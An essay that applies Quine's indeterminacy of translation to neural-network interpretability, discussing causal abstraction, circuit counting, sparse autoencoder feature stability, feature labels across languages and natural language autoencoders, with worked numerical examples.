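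Quine would probably have said that two incompatible readings of a network can both fit its weights. In *Word and Object* he considered the objection that a bilingual person must have the correct translations stored somewhere in the brain. He was willing to grant that the brain stores some set of translations, but replied that another bilingual could have an incompatible set and still speak both languages in exactly the same way. The corresponding reply about a network is that its weights determine what it computes, but both readings agree about what it computes.

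We can test this reply with a small example. A network chooses what a market stall should sell. Umbrellas earn £10 if it rains, sunglasses earn £30 if it stays dry, and each earns nothing otherwise. The network chooses umbrellas. We might suppose that it gives rain a probability of 0.8 and aims to earn as much as possible, since umbrellas then have expected earnings of 0.8 × £10 = £8 and sunglasses 0.2 × £30 = £6. But we might also suppose that it gives rain a probability of 0.5 and values a pound earned in the rain four times as much as a pound earned in dry weather. Umbrellas then score 0.5 × 4 × 10 = 20 and sunglasses score 0.5 × 30 = 15.

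These readings agree about every other choice too. If an option earns r in the rain and d in dry weather, then

0.5 × 4r + 0.5 × d = 2.5 × (0.8r + 0.2d)

so both readings rank all the options in the same order. They also continue to agree if the network learns from a forecast, because the forecast multiplies the odds of rain by the same factor on both readings. Decision theorists know this as the problem of state-dependent utility.

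The two readings fit the same dispositions to choose, but researchers might be able to decide between them by looking inside the network. They might find a single unit that rises and falls with the forecasts and currently has the value 0.8, or they might find a unit with the value 0.5 and a separate multiplier of 4 that the network applies to all earnings in the rain. Two such networks would behave identically, but the reading with a probability of 0.8 fits the first better, and the reading with 0.5 fits the second better. If each network divides into parts in only one way, internal facts can favour one reading even when behaviour fits both.

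A third network, however, might have learned only that earnings in the rain count four times as much as earnings in dry weather, with this ratio built into its weights. Nothing in the network would correspond to a probability as opposed to a preference, so there may be no fact about which reading is correct.

A follower of Quine could also reinterpret the unit with the value 0.8. It might represent a probability of 0.5, which the network has already multiplied by 4 and rescaled, since 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. This reading fits everything the researchers have found, but it requires two quantities where they can find only one. Quine's critics tend to think this makes the reading less likely to be true, while Quine would say it only makes the reading less convenient.

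### Ways to narrow the choice

The philosopher Gareth Evans argued in 1975 that a theory of what words refer to should explain how speakers understand new combinations of words. Suppose that speakers who see a brown rabbit with a white foot refuse to call it a "white gavagai". If "gavagai" referred to undetached rabbit parts and "white" to white things, they should accept the phrase, because the foot is a white rabbit part. To save this reading, a linguist could translate "white" as "part of a white animal", but she would need further changes to account for white paper and white clouds. Evans thought such changes explained nothing about how people use the word.

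This is a good reason to interpret the term as referring to rabbits rather than rabbit parts. It is less effective against proxy functions, because they reinterpret all the predicates by a single rule and don't change how the predicates combine.

Quine's linguist had to guess from the outside how a language combines names with predicates, but researchers can look inside a network for the mechanism. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment in which Feng and colleagues (2024) gave a language model sentences about where people lived. One probe identified names and another identified countries. A third matched each name to its country by finding activations that shared values in a particular subspace. Together the probes could recover statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". An experiment like this could help to show that one state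 functions as a name and another as part of a predicate, but not that the first state refers to Greg rather than to the universe minus Greg.

David Lewis proposed in 1983 that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things that share them are more alike. Being a rabbit is fairly natural, while being the universe minus a rabbit is not. If two interpretations fit a speaker's usage equally well, Lewis held, the correct one assigns more natural referents. Someone might object that a proxy function can reinterpret the word "natural" too. Lewis replied that what matters is whether our words actually refer to natural things, not whether the sentence "Our words refer to natural things" is true. This seems right, since a magnet attracts iron no matter how anyone interprets the word "attracts".

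Quine would have treated the preference for natural referents as a habit of translators. Linguists tend to assume that short words stand for whole, conspicuous objects, and he did not object to this as long as they did not mistake it for a law about speakers. Naturalness also has limited use in interpreting networks. It rules out the universe minus the cat as a referent, but it does little to decide between "plural" and "ends in s", because both are ordinary properties. If training has led a network to track a property that people have never noticed, a researcher who prefers properties that seem natural to her will describe it wrongly.

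Donald Davidson developed radical translation into radical interpretation, in which the interpreter has to work out a speaker's beliefs and meanings together. If someone calls a hare a rabbit, he may have mistaken the animal, or his word "rabbit" may cover hares as well. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter should prefer the interpretation that makes speakers mostly right and consistent. He argued that we could not identify what someone's beliefs were about if most of them were false. Quine also used a version of the principle, since he thought a translation manual was probably bad if it made speakers assert obvious contradictions.

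Charity creates a difficulty for interpretability, because an interpreter who cared only about making the network right would never find a misrepresentation. Such an interpreter would read the direction that responds to horses, and sometimes to cows at night, as "horse, or cow at night". Davidson therefore allowed for errors that the interpreter can explain, such as mistakes in poor light. He also accepted that several schemes might satisfy charity equally well, and he compared choosing between them to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The comparison works for proxy functions, because every sentence keeps its truth value, but it works less well for the market stall, where the two readings attribute different probabilities of rain to the network.

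John Searle argued in 1987 that the first-person point of view refutes Quine. Searle knows that when he says "rabbit" he means rabbits and not undetached rabbit parts, so if behaviour doesn't reveal the difference, he concludes, there must be more to meaning than behaviour. Quine would reply that "By 'rabbit' I mean rabbits" is a trivial remark within the speaker's own language and leaves open how someone else should translate "rabbit". Searle has a point, since we couldn't follow the "gavagai" example without grasping the difference between meaning rabbits and meaning their parts. But his argument doesn't help us interpret networks, because a language model can also produce the sentence "By 'rabbit' I mean rabbits", and researchers would then have to interpret that sentence too.

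### Thought logs

Davidson's interpreter starts from behaviour, but in 1974 Lewis described a version of radical interpretation that starts from all the physical facts. He imagined a man named Karl whom we know completely as a physical system, and asked how we could work out what Karl believes, wants and means by his words. Lewis's constraints included that Karl should mostly believe what his evidence supports, and that his beliefs and desires should make sense of his actions. Lewis held, as a credo and not as a proven result, that the right constraints would not allow two perfect solutions. If someone proved that the known constraints allowed two, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints.

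Chalmers proposes a similar project for AI systems. It starts from computational facts such as weights, activations, inputs, outputs and training history, along with relevant facts about the environment. He calls it propositional interpretability because it aims to identify propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to rain. This requires more than identifying concepts, because a model in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know whether the proposition is a goal, a belief or only a supposition.

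The long-term aim is a thought log, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. In Chalmers's example, a chess program has the goal of winning. It judges, with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8, that it will win if it moves its queen to f8. It then adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it.

Existing methods are a long way from producing such logs. Even sparse autoencoders, which unlike probes need no list of targets, are better at finding concepts than whole propositions. It can also be unclear which beliefs a log should record. For example, Chalmers discusses a method for editing a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model recommends travelling to Rome to see the tower but does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". For models whose answers change with the prompt, Chalmers suggests that we might borrow Eric Schwitzgebel's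 idea of "in-between believing", which describes people who neither clearly believe something nor clearly fail to believe it.

Chalmers observes that theories that base content on how a system uses its states "often leave many indeterminacies", but he does not estimate how many would remain in a finished log of a system's attitudes if the theory also took account of information. He thinks a complete theory of mental content, together with complete knowledge of a system's algorithm and environment, should determine the system's attitudes. But nobody has such a theory, and he grants that one may not be possible.

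*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, applies Quine's and Davidson's arguments to thought logging. According to interpretivism, a system's attitudes are whatever best makes sense of its behaviour and internal organisation. If so, incompatible sets of attitudes might do this equally well, and the contents of the log would depend on choices the interpreter had already made. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretivism or find stricter constraints. Rejecting it would do little damage to Chalmers's position, because he also draws on theories that base content on information or on a system's history.

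But giving up interpretivism would not remove every case of this kind. For the market-stall network that has only a ratio built into its weights, one log would record a credence of 0.8 in rain, and another a credence of 0.5 and a strong preference for earning money in the rain. If it rains on four days out of five, the principle of charity favours 0.8, because the evidence supports that credence. Researchers would then be relying on the weather records and that principle, not on anything they had found in the network. Logging only the ratio, which both readings share, would be more accurate.

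## How many descriptions fit the same network

Two networks can compute the same function with different activations. Suppose a layer without a nonlinearity produces the activations (3, 1), and the network multiplies them by the output weights (2, −1) and adds the results, which gives 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. If we rotate both pairs by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x), the activations become (−1, 3), the weights become (1, 2), and the output is still (−1) × 1 + 3 × 2 = 5. Any other angle also works. If we adjust the layer's own weights so that it produces the rotated activations, the network's output stays the same for every input.

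Someone who sees only the outputs therefore can't tell which activations produced them. But a researcher who inspects the activations can tell the original network from the rotated one, because the original still has a 3 in its first neuron.

Nonlinear rules also remove most of this freedom. If the layer replaces negative values with zero, (3, 1) stays the same but (−1, 3) becomes (0, 3), and the output of the rotated network changes from 5 to 6. We can still reorder the neurons along with their weights, since (1, 3) with (−1, 2) gives 5. We can also scale a neuron up and its outgoing weight down, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Doubling the first neuron and halving its weight gives (6, 1) with (1, −1), and the output is again 5. These changes affect only the order and units of the recorded activations, so they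 do not undermine the claim that a particular neuron represents something.

### Testing whether a network follows an algorithm

Researchers can know every activation in a network without knowing which algorithm it carries out. They use causal abstraction to test whether it carries out a particular simpler algorithm. This method requires a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. If the network does carry out the algorithm, changing an activation should affect the network's output in the same way that changing the matching variable affects the algorithm's output.

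A network can compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, as follows. Its first neuron, h₁, adds the inputs. Its second, h₂, adds them, subtracts 1, and replaces any negative result with zero. The output is h₁ − 2h₂, and anything above 0.5 counts as a 1.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

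A researcher might propose that the network works out whether at least one input is 1 (OR) and whether both are (AND), and answers 1 if OR is true and AND is false. On this proposal, OR is true when h₁ is above zero, and AND is true when h₂ is above zero. An interchange intervention tests the proposal in four steps:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as (0, 1). The activations are (1, 0).
2. Run it on a source input, such as (1, 1), and record h₂, which is 1.
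3. Run the base input again with this value of h₂ in place of the original. The output is 1 − 2 = −1, which counts as 0.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. OR is true in the base and AND is true in the source, so the algorithm also answers 0.

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. The OR-and-AND algorithm agrees with the network on all 16 pairs of base and source inputs, whichever neuron we swap.

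Another researcher might propose that h₁ holds the XOR and the output just copies it. A probe could support this, because h₁ equals 1 exactly when the XOR is true. But if we replace h₁ on input (0, 0) with its value from (1, 1), the network outputs 2, which counts as 1, while the copying algorithm outputs 0. The network and the algorithm agree on only 11 of the 16 swaps, an IIA of about 0.69, so the interventions rule out a hypothesis that a probe would have supported.

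Swap tests can also fail to settle where a variable is located. Suppose a third neuron, h₃, duplicates h₂, and the output is h₁ − h₂ − h₃. The claim that AND is in h₂ alone and the claim that it is in h₃ alone both pass every test that swaps one neuron at a time. Swapping two at once rules out both claims. Take the base (1, 1), with h₁ from (0, 1) and h₂ from (0, 0). The network outputs 1 − 0 − 1 = 0, but it would output 1 if AND were in h₂ alone. The same test with h₃ in place of h₂ rules out the other claim. The claim that AND is in h₂ and h₃ together passes every test. The one-neuron swaps therefore left the location underdetermined, even though there was a fact about it.

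### Counting the explanations of small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted descriptions that fit equally well in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR. In it, they found 85 circuits, meaning subsets of the neurons and connections that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. They then labelled each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate consistent with its activations, and found an average of 535.8 complete labellings per circuit.

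The researchers also tried the opposite order, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They listed 56 formulas for XOR but tested only two on this network. Both had perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and together they fit the network in 159 different ways.

As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

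Many of these explanations are compatible. A person can live with either kidney alone, but this doesn't make it indeterminate which kidney cleans their blood, since both do. Similarly, if either of two circuits is enough to compute XOR, the network may be using both. The explanations conflict only if a researcher claims to have found *the* circuit. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, on which an explanation has to account for every state of the network and justify leaving any part out, so describing only one of the two circuits would not be enough.

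Some of the labellings conflict because the labels are too coarse. In the XOR network, h₁ can be 0, 1 or 2. It matches OR if we put the threshold between 0 and 1, and AND if we put it between 1 and 2. Here the output rules out the AND label, because h₁ and h₂ would then both indicate only whether both inputs are 1, which isn't enough to compute XOR. If another neuron carried OR, the AND label would also be consistent with the activations, but h₁ would still count how many inputs are 1, which neither label fully describes. There is a fact about what such a neuron computes, but there may be no fact about which yes-or-no label is right for it.

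Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can decide between the remaining explanations, because it would be odd to dismiss a completely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron. In their experiments, preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. They compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world with different quantities but predict the same results. This is an example of underdetermination, but physicists know how to translate between the two versions, and many would regard them as one theory. If two algorithms for a network can be translated into each other in the same way, we lose little by not choosing between them.

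These experiments used tiny networks, and large language models may behave differently, but the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger ones.

### Maps that do the work themselves

Matching each variable with a few neurons is often too restrictive, since networks can spread information over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map to rewrite a layer's activations in new coordinates. They make the swap in those coordinates and then reverse the map, so that the network can continue from ordinary activations. In most work the map is linear, in effect a rotation. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens without that restriction.

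They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs the task, under a few assumptions. The most important are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output. A complicated enough map can then recover the network's input from the activation, compute the value the algorithm's variable should have, and store it in a coordinate of its own. After a swap, the reverse map can return an activation that produces whatever output the algorithm requires. Because the map can supply the algorithm itself, the fit doesn't show that the network implements it.

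Their experiments went further than the theorem, because the method also worked on networks that could not perform the task. The researchers gave Pythia language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm's one internal variable represented the order in which the names appeared. The researchers achieved an IIA of 100% on models with random weights by using nonlinear maps. They also matched the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, although neither had learned the task.

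Sutter and colleagues' result shows that IIA with unlimited maps gives no information about what a trained network computes. This does not make the network's computation indeterminate, just as a bathroom scale that reads 70 kilograms for everyone does not mean that people have no definite weight.

A better test would distinguish trained networks from untrained ones, and two findings suggest how. First, a map tested on names absent from its training data had low IIA, so it had partly memorised the names instead of finding a general variable. Second, simpler maps worked better as the model trained. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, started to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage, including before any training. Maps of one or two layers reached perfect scores only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model.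 Training seems to make the variable easier to find, as we should expect if the model learns to use it.

The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps can miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, while no principle limits how complicated a nonlinear map may be. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to favour linear maps here because the scores of those maps follow the model's own performance more closely, but they admit that they cannot justify this formally. One reason to favour linear maps is that the next layer starts by taking weighted sums, so it can use linearly stored information immediately. It also seems reasonable to reject any map that extracts more than the remaining layers could. Researchers may still get different answers from the maps this allows, and where they do, the choice of algorithm remains underdetermined until they find a better test.

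### Whether sparse autoencoders find the real units

Sparse autoencoders do not start from an algorithm, and researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the features that a network really uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (the units have no smaller parts). They tested whether dictionaries of different sizes were complete and atomic.

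To test whether a smaller dictionary was complete, researchers added features to it from a larger one, one at a time. Many of these features improved the reconstruction of the activations, which meant they captured something the smaller dictionary had missed. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features for the language model GPT-2 had one for the phrase "make sure", while a dictionary of 768 had nothing similar.

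To test whether features are atomic, meaning that they can't be broken down further, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a large dictionary. It broke down a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This is limited evidence against atomicity, because the parts found across the dictionary accounted for only about 55% of the variation in its directions. Having parts also wouldn't prevent a feature from being real, just as it doesn't prevent water from being a real substance.

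Larger dictionaries might contain compound features because training penalises the use of many features at once. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and shape, uses two of them to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, uses only one. Training therefore favours the nine, even if the network itself uses six.

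Paulo and Belrose tested uniqueness more directly by training pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They then paired each feature in one autoencoder's dictionary with a feature in the other's, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. For the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features in a dictionary of about 131,000 had a close match. The figure was 42% for a smaller dictionary trained on a smaller model, Pythia 160M. Even when they trained nine dictionaries for that model, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight.

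Some of the unmatched features have clear meanings that predict well when the features are active, so they are not all noise. An older autoencoder design produced more stable features than the newer one behind these figures. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data for the model Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). After 5 million tokens, the reconstructions were nearly as good as the reference's, but only 2% of the features matched. After 50 million, 29% matched. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct activations about equally well while containing mostly different features.

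There are at least two explanations for this. A model may have more real features than one dictionary can hold, so each dictionary finds a different selection. No single dictionary could then determine which features are real, but training more of them would help. Alternatively, the unmatched features may be different ways of dividing up the same thing. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and others, who found that unstable features cluster in small subspaces that recur across training runs. This resembles the engineer's round cloud of points, which determined the sheet of paper but not the two arrows she drew on it. If nothing in the network's behaviour distinguishes one pair of arrows from another, there is no fact about which pair it uses. Only the subspace, not the individual directions within it, would then be a determinate vehicle.

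### The strong feature hypothesis

The hope of finding a network's real units depends on what critics call the strong feature hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network computes entirely by manipulating directions in activation space, and each direction has a single meaning that people can understand on its own. If so, a complete list of features would fully describe the network. Paulo and Belrose mention the safety plan behind this idea, which is to list every feature in a model and check, for example, that the model will never lie.

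Leask and colleagues credit the example of colours and shapes to Lewis Smith, who argued against the hypothesis in 2024. Researchers have found many directions that represent something, but this supports only the weaker claim that networks represent some things as directions. It is also unclear what counts as a single meaning. "Dog" seems like one concept, but so does "greyhound", and nothing obvious determines which of them a network should represent separately.

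Some internal states may play a role in a network's algorithm without corresponding to any feature shared by the texts that activate them. For example, a network might count how many times it has repeated a step. The texts on which this count is high could have nothing in common, so someone who looked only at those texts would call the state meaningless, even though anyone who knew the algorithm would understand it immediately.

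A network might also have knowledge that none of its states represents. A chess program may choose one move over another because it has searched millions of continuations, without storing the reason in any state. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. He argued that some knowledge must be tacit, because a system that had to look up a rule every time it acted would need another rule for using the first, and so on without end. If a network's knowledge of something is only tacit, it is a mistake to look for the direction that represents it. This differs from indeterminacy because there is definitely no such direction.

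Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott question the field more broadly in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that large models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists do not study one molecule at a time. A model's weights take up terabytes, and if a paragraph could explain what they do, we probably wouldn't have needed such a large model. A short explanation also leaves out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They add that the field has a poor record. For example, one popular method is meant to highlight the parts of an image that influence a classifier, but a 2020 study found that the highlights barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values.

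These are good reasons to expect interpretability to be difficult, but a network can be hard to interpret and still have determinate representations. Similarly, each molecule in the atmosphere has a position even though no forecaster will ever know it. Hendrycks and Hiscott's alternative is representation engineering, in which researchers look for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and change those patterns to control a model, but they still have to determine what a pattern represents.

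### When the evidence allows only one answer

Mathematicians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely, up to a known set of equivalents. Joshi and colleagues stress that identifiability results establish what researchers can recover from their evidence, not which entities exist. These results still limit how many descriptions can fit the same network.

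One result applies to the last layer of a language model, where behaviour turns out to fix more than the opening example suggests. The model gives each possible next word w a score, h(x) · u_w, where h(x) is the final activation for the input x and u_w is a list of output weights for that word. Its probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose a second model, with final activations h′(x) of the same length n and output weights u′_w, always gives the same probabilities. Then, for every word w and some fixed reference word 0,

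h(x) · (u_w − u_0) = h′(x) · (u′_w − u′_0)

Choose n words for which the differences in weights point in n independent directions in each model, and write these differences as the rows of two matrices, D and D′. Then D h(x) = D′ h′(x), and so

h′(x) = D′⁻¹D h(x)

The matrix D′⁻¹D is the same for every input, so the two sets of final activations differ only by a fixed linear map. If a linear probe can read grammatical number from one model's last layer, another linear probe can read it from the other's. But a linear map can change angles, so two directions at right angles in one model may be nearly parallel in the other. The result also applies only to the last layer, and it assumes that the two models give exactly the same probabilities, which separately trained models never do.

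To recover individual directions, researchers need further assumptions, such as sparsity. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list, and that the amount of each direction can be recovered from the activation. They also assume that every combination of K directions occurs, with enough variation in the amounts. They prove that, apart from its order, the list is unique among efficient lists that describe the activations exactly. A shorter list would need at least twice as many directions for some inputs.

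They illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word is convenient until he wants to describe a tree on its own, which he would have to call something like a "nosidewalk sidewalktree". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" serve him better. The same reasoning counts against the nine compound features for colours and shapes. If some inputs are strongly blue and only vaguely square, and others are the reverse, no multiple of a single "blue square" direction can describe both.

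However, the example of colours and shapes does not meet the theorem's conditions, because some of its features, such as being blue all over and being red all over, never occur together. Real text must contain many such pairs. The proof also assumes that the network has a list of this kind. Peng and colleagues accept that their theorem does not show this, and say that its conclusion is so strong that one could take it as evidence against the assumption.

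They therefore tested its consequences by training dictionaries on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. If the list exists, small dictionaries should recover its most common features and larger ones should keep them. In dictionaries with about 4,000 features, about 70% had matches in every larger dictionary, the largest of which had 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, while an older method that does not rely on sparsity mostly produced no shared features. Some broad features disappeared as dictionaries grew but came back when the dictionaries grew further, as the theory predicts.

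These figures look much better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the experiments measured different things. Peng and colleagues looked for the features of a small dictionary in much larger ones, which offer more candidates for a match. Paulo and Belrose compared large dictionaries of equal size, where rare features have more influence on the result. Both findings would make sense if common features are stable and rare ones are not, but Paulo and Belrose's data only partly support this. The most frequently active features recurred in all nine of their dictionaries and the rarest did not, yet many unmatched features were also fairly common.

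Recovering a feature also requires data in which it varies independently of others. Joshi and colleagues describe a method that learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few respects. It can recover the features that vary, but not their order or scale. If the tone of the texts changes whenever their topic does, the method cannot separate tone from topic. More varied texts would solve this unless the network itself never separates the two. Harding thought the content might be indeterminate in that kind of case.

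Even a unique list of directions would establish only which directions carry content, because Quine's proxy functions could still assign a different content to each direction.

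## Translating activations into English and between networks

Researchers usually describe what a direction represents with a short English label, such as "mentions of coffee". A complete list of labels for a network would resemble one of Quine's translation manuals, though Quine was writing about the sentences people speak rather than directions in activation space. As with a manual, we can ask whether each label is right and whether a very different list would fit just as well.

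### How features get their labels

A sparse autoencoder can produce millions of features, far too many for people to label by hand, so researchers use a language model to describe them. They show the model the passages on which a feature is most active and ask what the passages have in common. To score the description, they ask a model to use it to predict the feature's activity on other passages, then measure how closely the predictions correlate with the actual activity.

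The labels therefore depend on the inputs that activate a feature, mainly those that activate it most, and not on how the feature affects the output. Quine's linguist, by contrast, asked "Gavagai?" both when there was a rabbit and when there wasn't, because she could learn as much from a "no" as from a "yes". Scoring a label on other passages is a partial check of this kind, but a random selection may miss the rare passage that would show the label is bad. A good score is also weak evidence by itself, since labels can score well even on untrained networks.

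In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined the labels of features in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They first confirmed that the method can work. One feature, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese. When they amplified it and asked the model to complete "My favorite drink is", the answer changed from a margarita to coffee.

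Other labels were wrong. A feature in a later layer is labelled "references to coffee", but it responds to the letters "coff" and so is also active on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed this feature and gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, it continued with words like "casket" instead of its usual "coffin". A feature labelled as being about Morocco is also active on "morsel" and "morals". Another, labelled as being about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, is active on text about a photographer adjusting a camera's exposure.

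The inputs that activate the coffin feature and the effects of suppressing it both fit the description "words that start with 'coff'" but not "coffee". The label "coffee" is a mistake that a few more test passages would have revealed, not a case of indeterminacy.

Five features in a single layer, whose labels all mention coffee, are harder to interpret. One label is about coffee and wine, another about cafés and a third about coffee's cultural significance. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms for each label and measured how active all five features were on each set. If the labels described real differences, each feature should have been the most active on the terms written for its label, but only two of the five were.

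Perhaps the features differ in ways that the labels don't capture. The feature for coffee and wine, for example, mostly responds to what follows "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", and doesn't respond to the word "coffee" on its own. Or perhaps the autoencoder has divided one region of activation space arbitrarily, as it may do when two dictionaries for the same network contain different features. In that case, better labels could still describe when each of the five features is active, but those differences would come from the autoencoder and not from the language model.

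Steering was also unreliable. Amplifying a tennis feature a little changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only amplifying it more produced tennis. Ronge and colleagues picked their examples to show what can go wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how many labels are bad. They conclude that what a feature represents matters less for safety than what happens when we manipulate it and whether we can reliably predict this. But I think the two questions are hard to separate.

 
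Anyone who believed that the coffin feature was about coffee would have failed to predict the change in the funeral sentence.

### The same meaning in other languages

A label such as "political leaders" implies that the feature will be active on sentences about political leaders in any language. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with English, Russian and Serbian versions of 300 sentences. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a simple rule converts one into the other, so the researcher can change the script without changing the words.

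Karne first compared the sets of features that were active at the end of each sentence in Gemma-3-27B. Each pair's score was the number of features active on both sentences divided by the number active on at least one. If two sentences each activate 15 features and share 8 of them, the score is 8/22, or about 0.36. An English sentence and a reworded Russian translation of it scored 0.39 on average, while unrelated sentences scored 0.13. Since the two versions differ in words, grammar and alphabet, much of the overlap probably reflects meaning.

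To test individual labels, Karne selected features that were active on both the English sentence and the reworded Russian one, and whose labels described a topic rather than a language or a particular wording. The table shows how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
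| Russian, original translation | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

The selection favored English and Russian, so Karne treats the gap between them and Serbian as an upper bound. But it favored neither Serbian alphabet, and in layer 53 the features still missed the Cyrillic versions 1.35 times as often as the Latin ones. Karne suggests this is because Serbian Cyrillic is rare in training text.

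A feature that is active on sentences about political leaders, except those in Serbian Cyrillic, may represent political leaders and sometimes fail to detect them, much as a person who reads Cyrillic slowly may miss a word without having a different concept of a leader. Or it may represent something narrower, such as political leaders in familiar kinds of text, in which case its inactivity on Cyrillic is not an error. This is the disjunction problem again, and measuring the miss rate more precisely would not solve it. Karne recommends treating a label as a claim about the inputs on which the feature works best, which is sensible for anyone who relies on labels, whichever description is correct.

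Other languages can also rule out bad translations. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for features for number, gender and tense in two language models. They trained probes for these properties in up to 23 languages and found the 32 features that most influenced each probe. For some properties, up to half of these features were the same across languages. Ablating the features shared by two or more languages reduced the probes' average accuracy to 61% in one model. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of them caused most of that drop, reducing accuracy to 64%.

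These results are about what probes use, but the researchers also tested the model's own behaviour by changing one feature while it translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. This was often enough to turn a present tense into a past tense or a singular into a plural, usually without affecting other properties. For some properties one feature was not enough, and the researchers had to adjust the strength of the change for each property and language.

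This helps with an ambiguity from earlier sections, whether a state represents "plural" or "ends in s". German and Turkish form most plurals without an "s", so a feature that tracks plurals in all these languages is not just detecting the letter. Turkish could also separate two readings that coincide in English, grammatical plural and more than one thing. A Turkish noun stays singular after a number, so "two dogs" is *iki köpek*, literally "two dog". A feature for the grammatical plural should be inactive on *köpek* here, while a feature for more than one thing should be active. Brinkmann and colleagues warn that models probably don't categorize things as people do, so a feature might match neither reading. We would then have learned something about the feature, and could describe it with a longer label.

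### Turning a whole activation into text

Feature labels describe one direction at a time. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a method that describes an entire activation in a few short paragraphs. It is called a natural language autoencoder, and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how it works. It consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer, V, receives an activation h and writes a text about it. The reconstructor, R, receives only the text and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the average squared error of this round trip:

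L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of L to the error from always guessing the average activation. If that error is 1 and L, the reconstruction error, is 0.3, the fraction is 0.7.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, since researchers know the activation it should produce. The verbalizer has no known correct text, so it learns by reinforcement. It generates several texts, and training favours those from which the reconstructor recovers the activation best.

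Untrained copies of the model write nonsense when they receive an activation in place of a word, so the researchers first had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read passages and summarise what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this, the reconstructions usually explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Training on the round trip from activation to text and back raised this to 60–80%.

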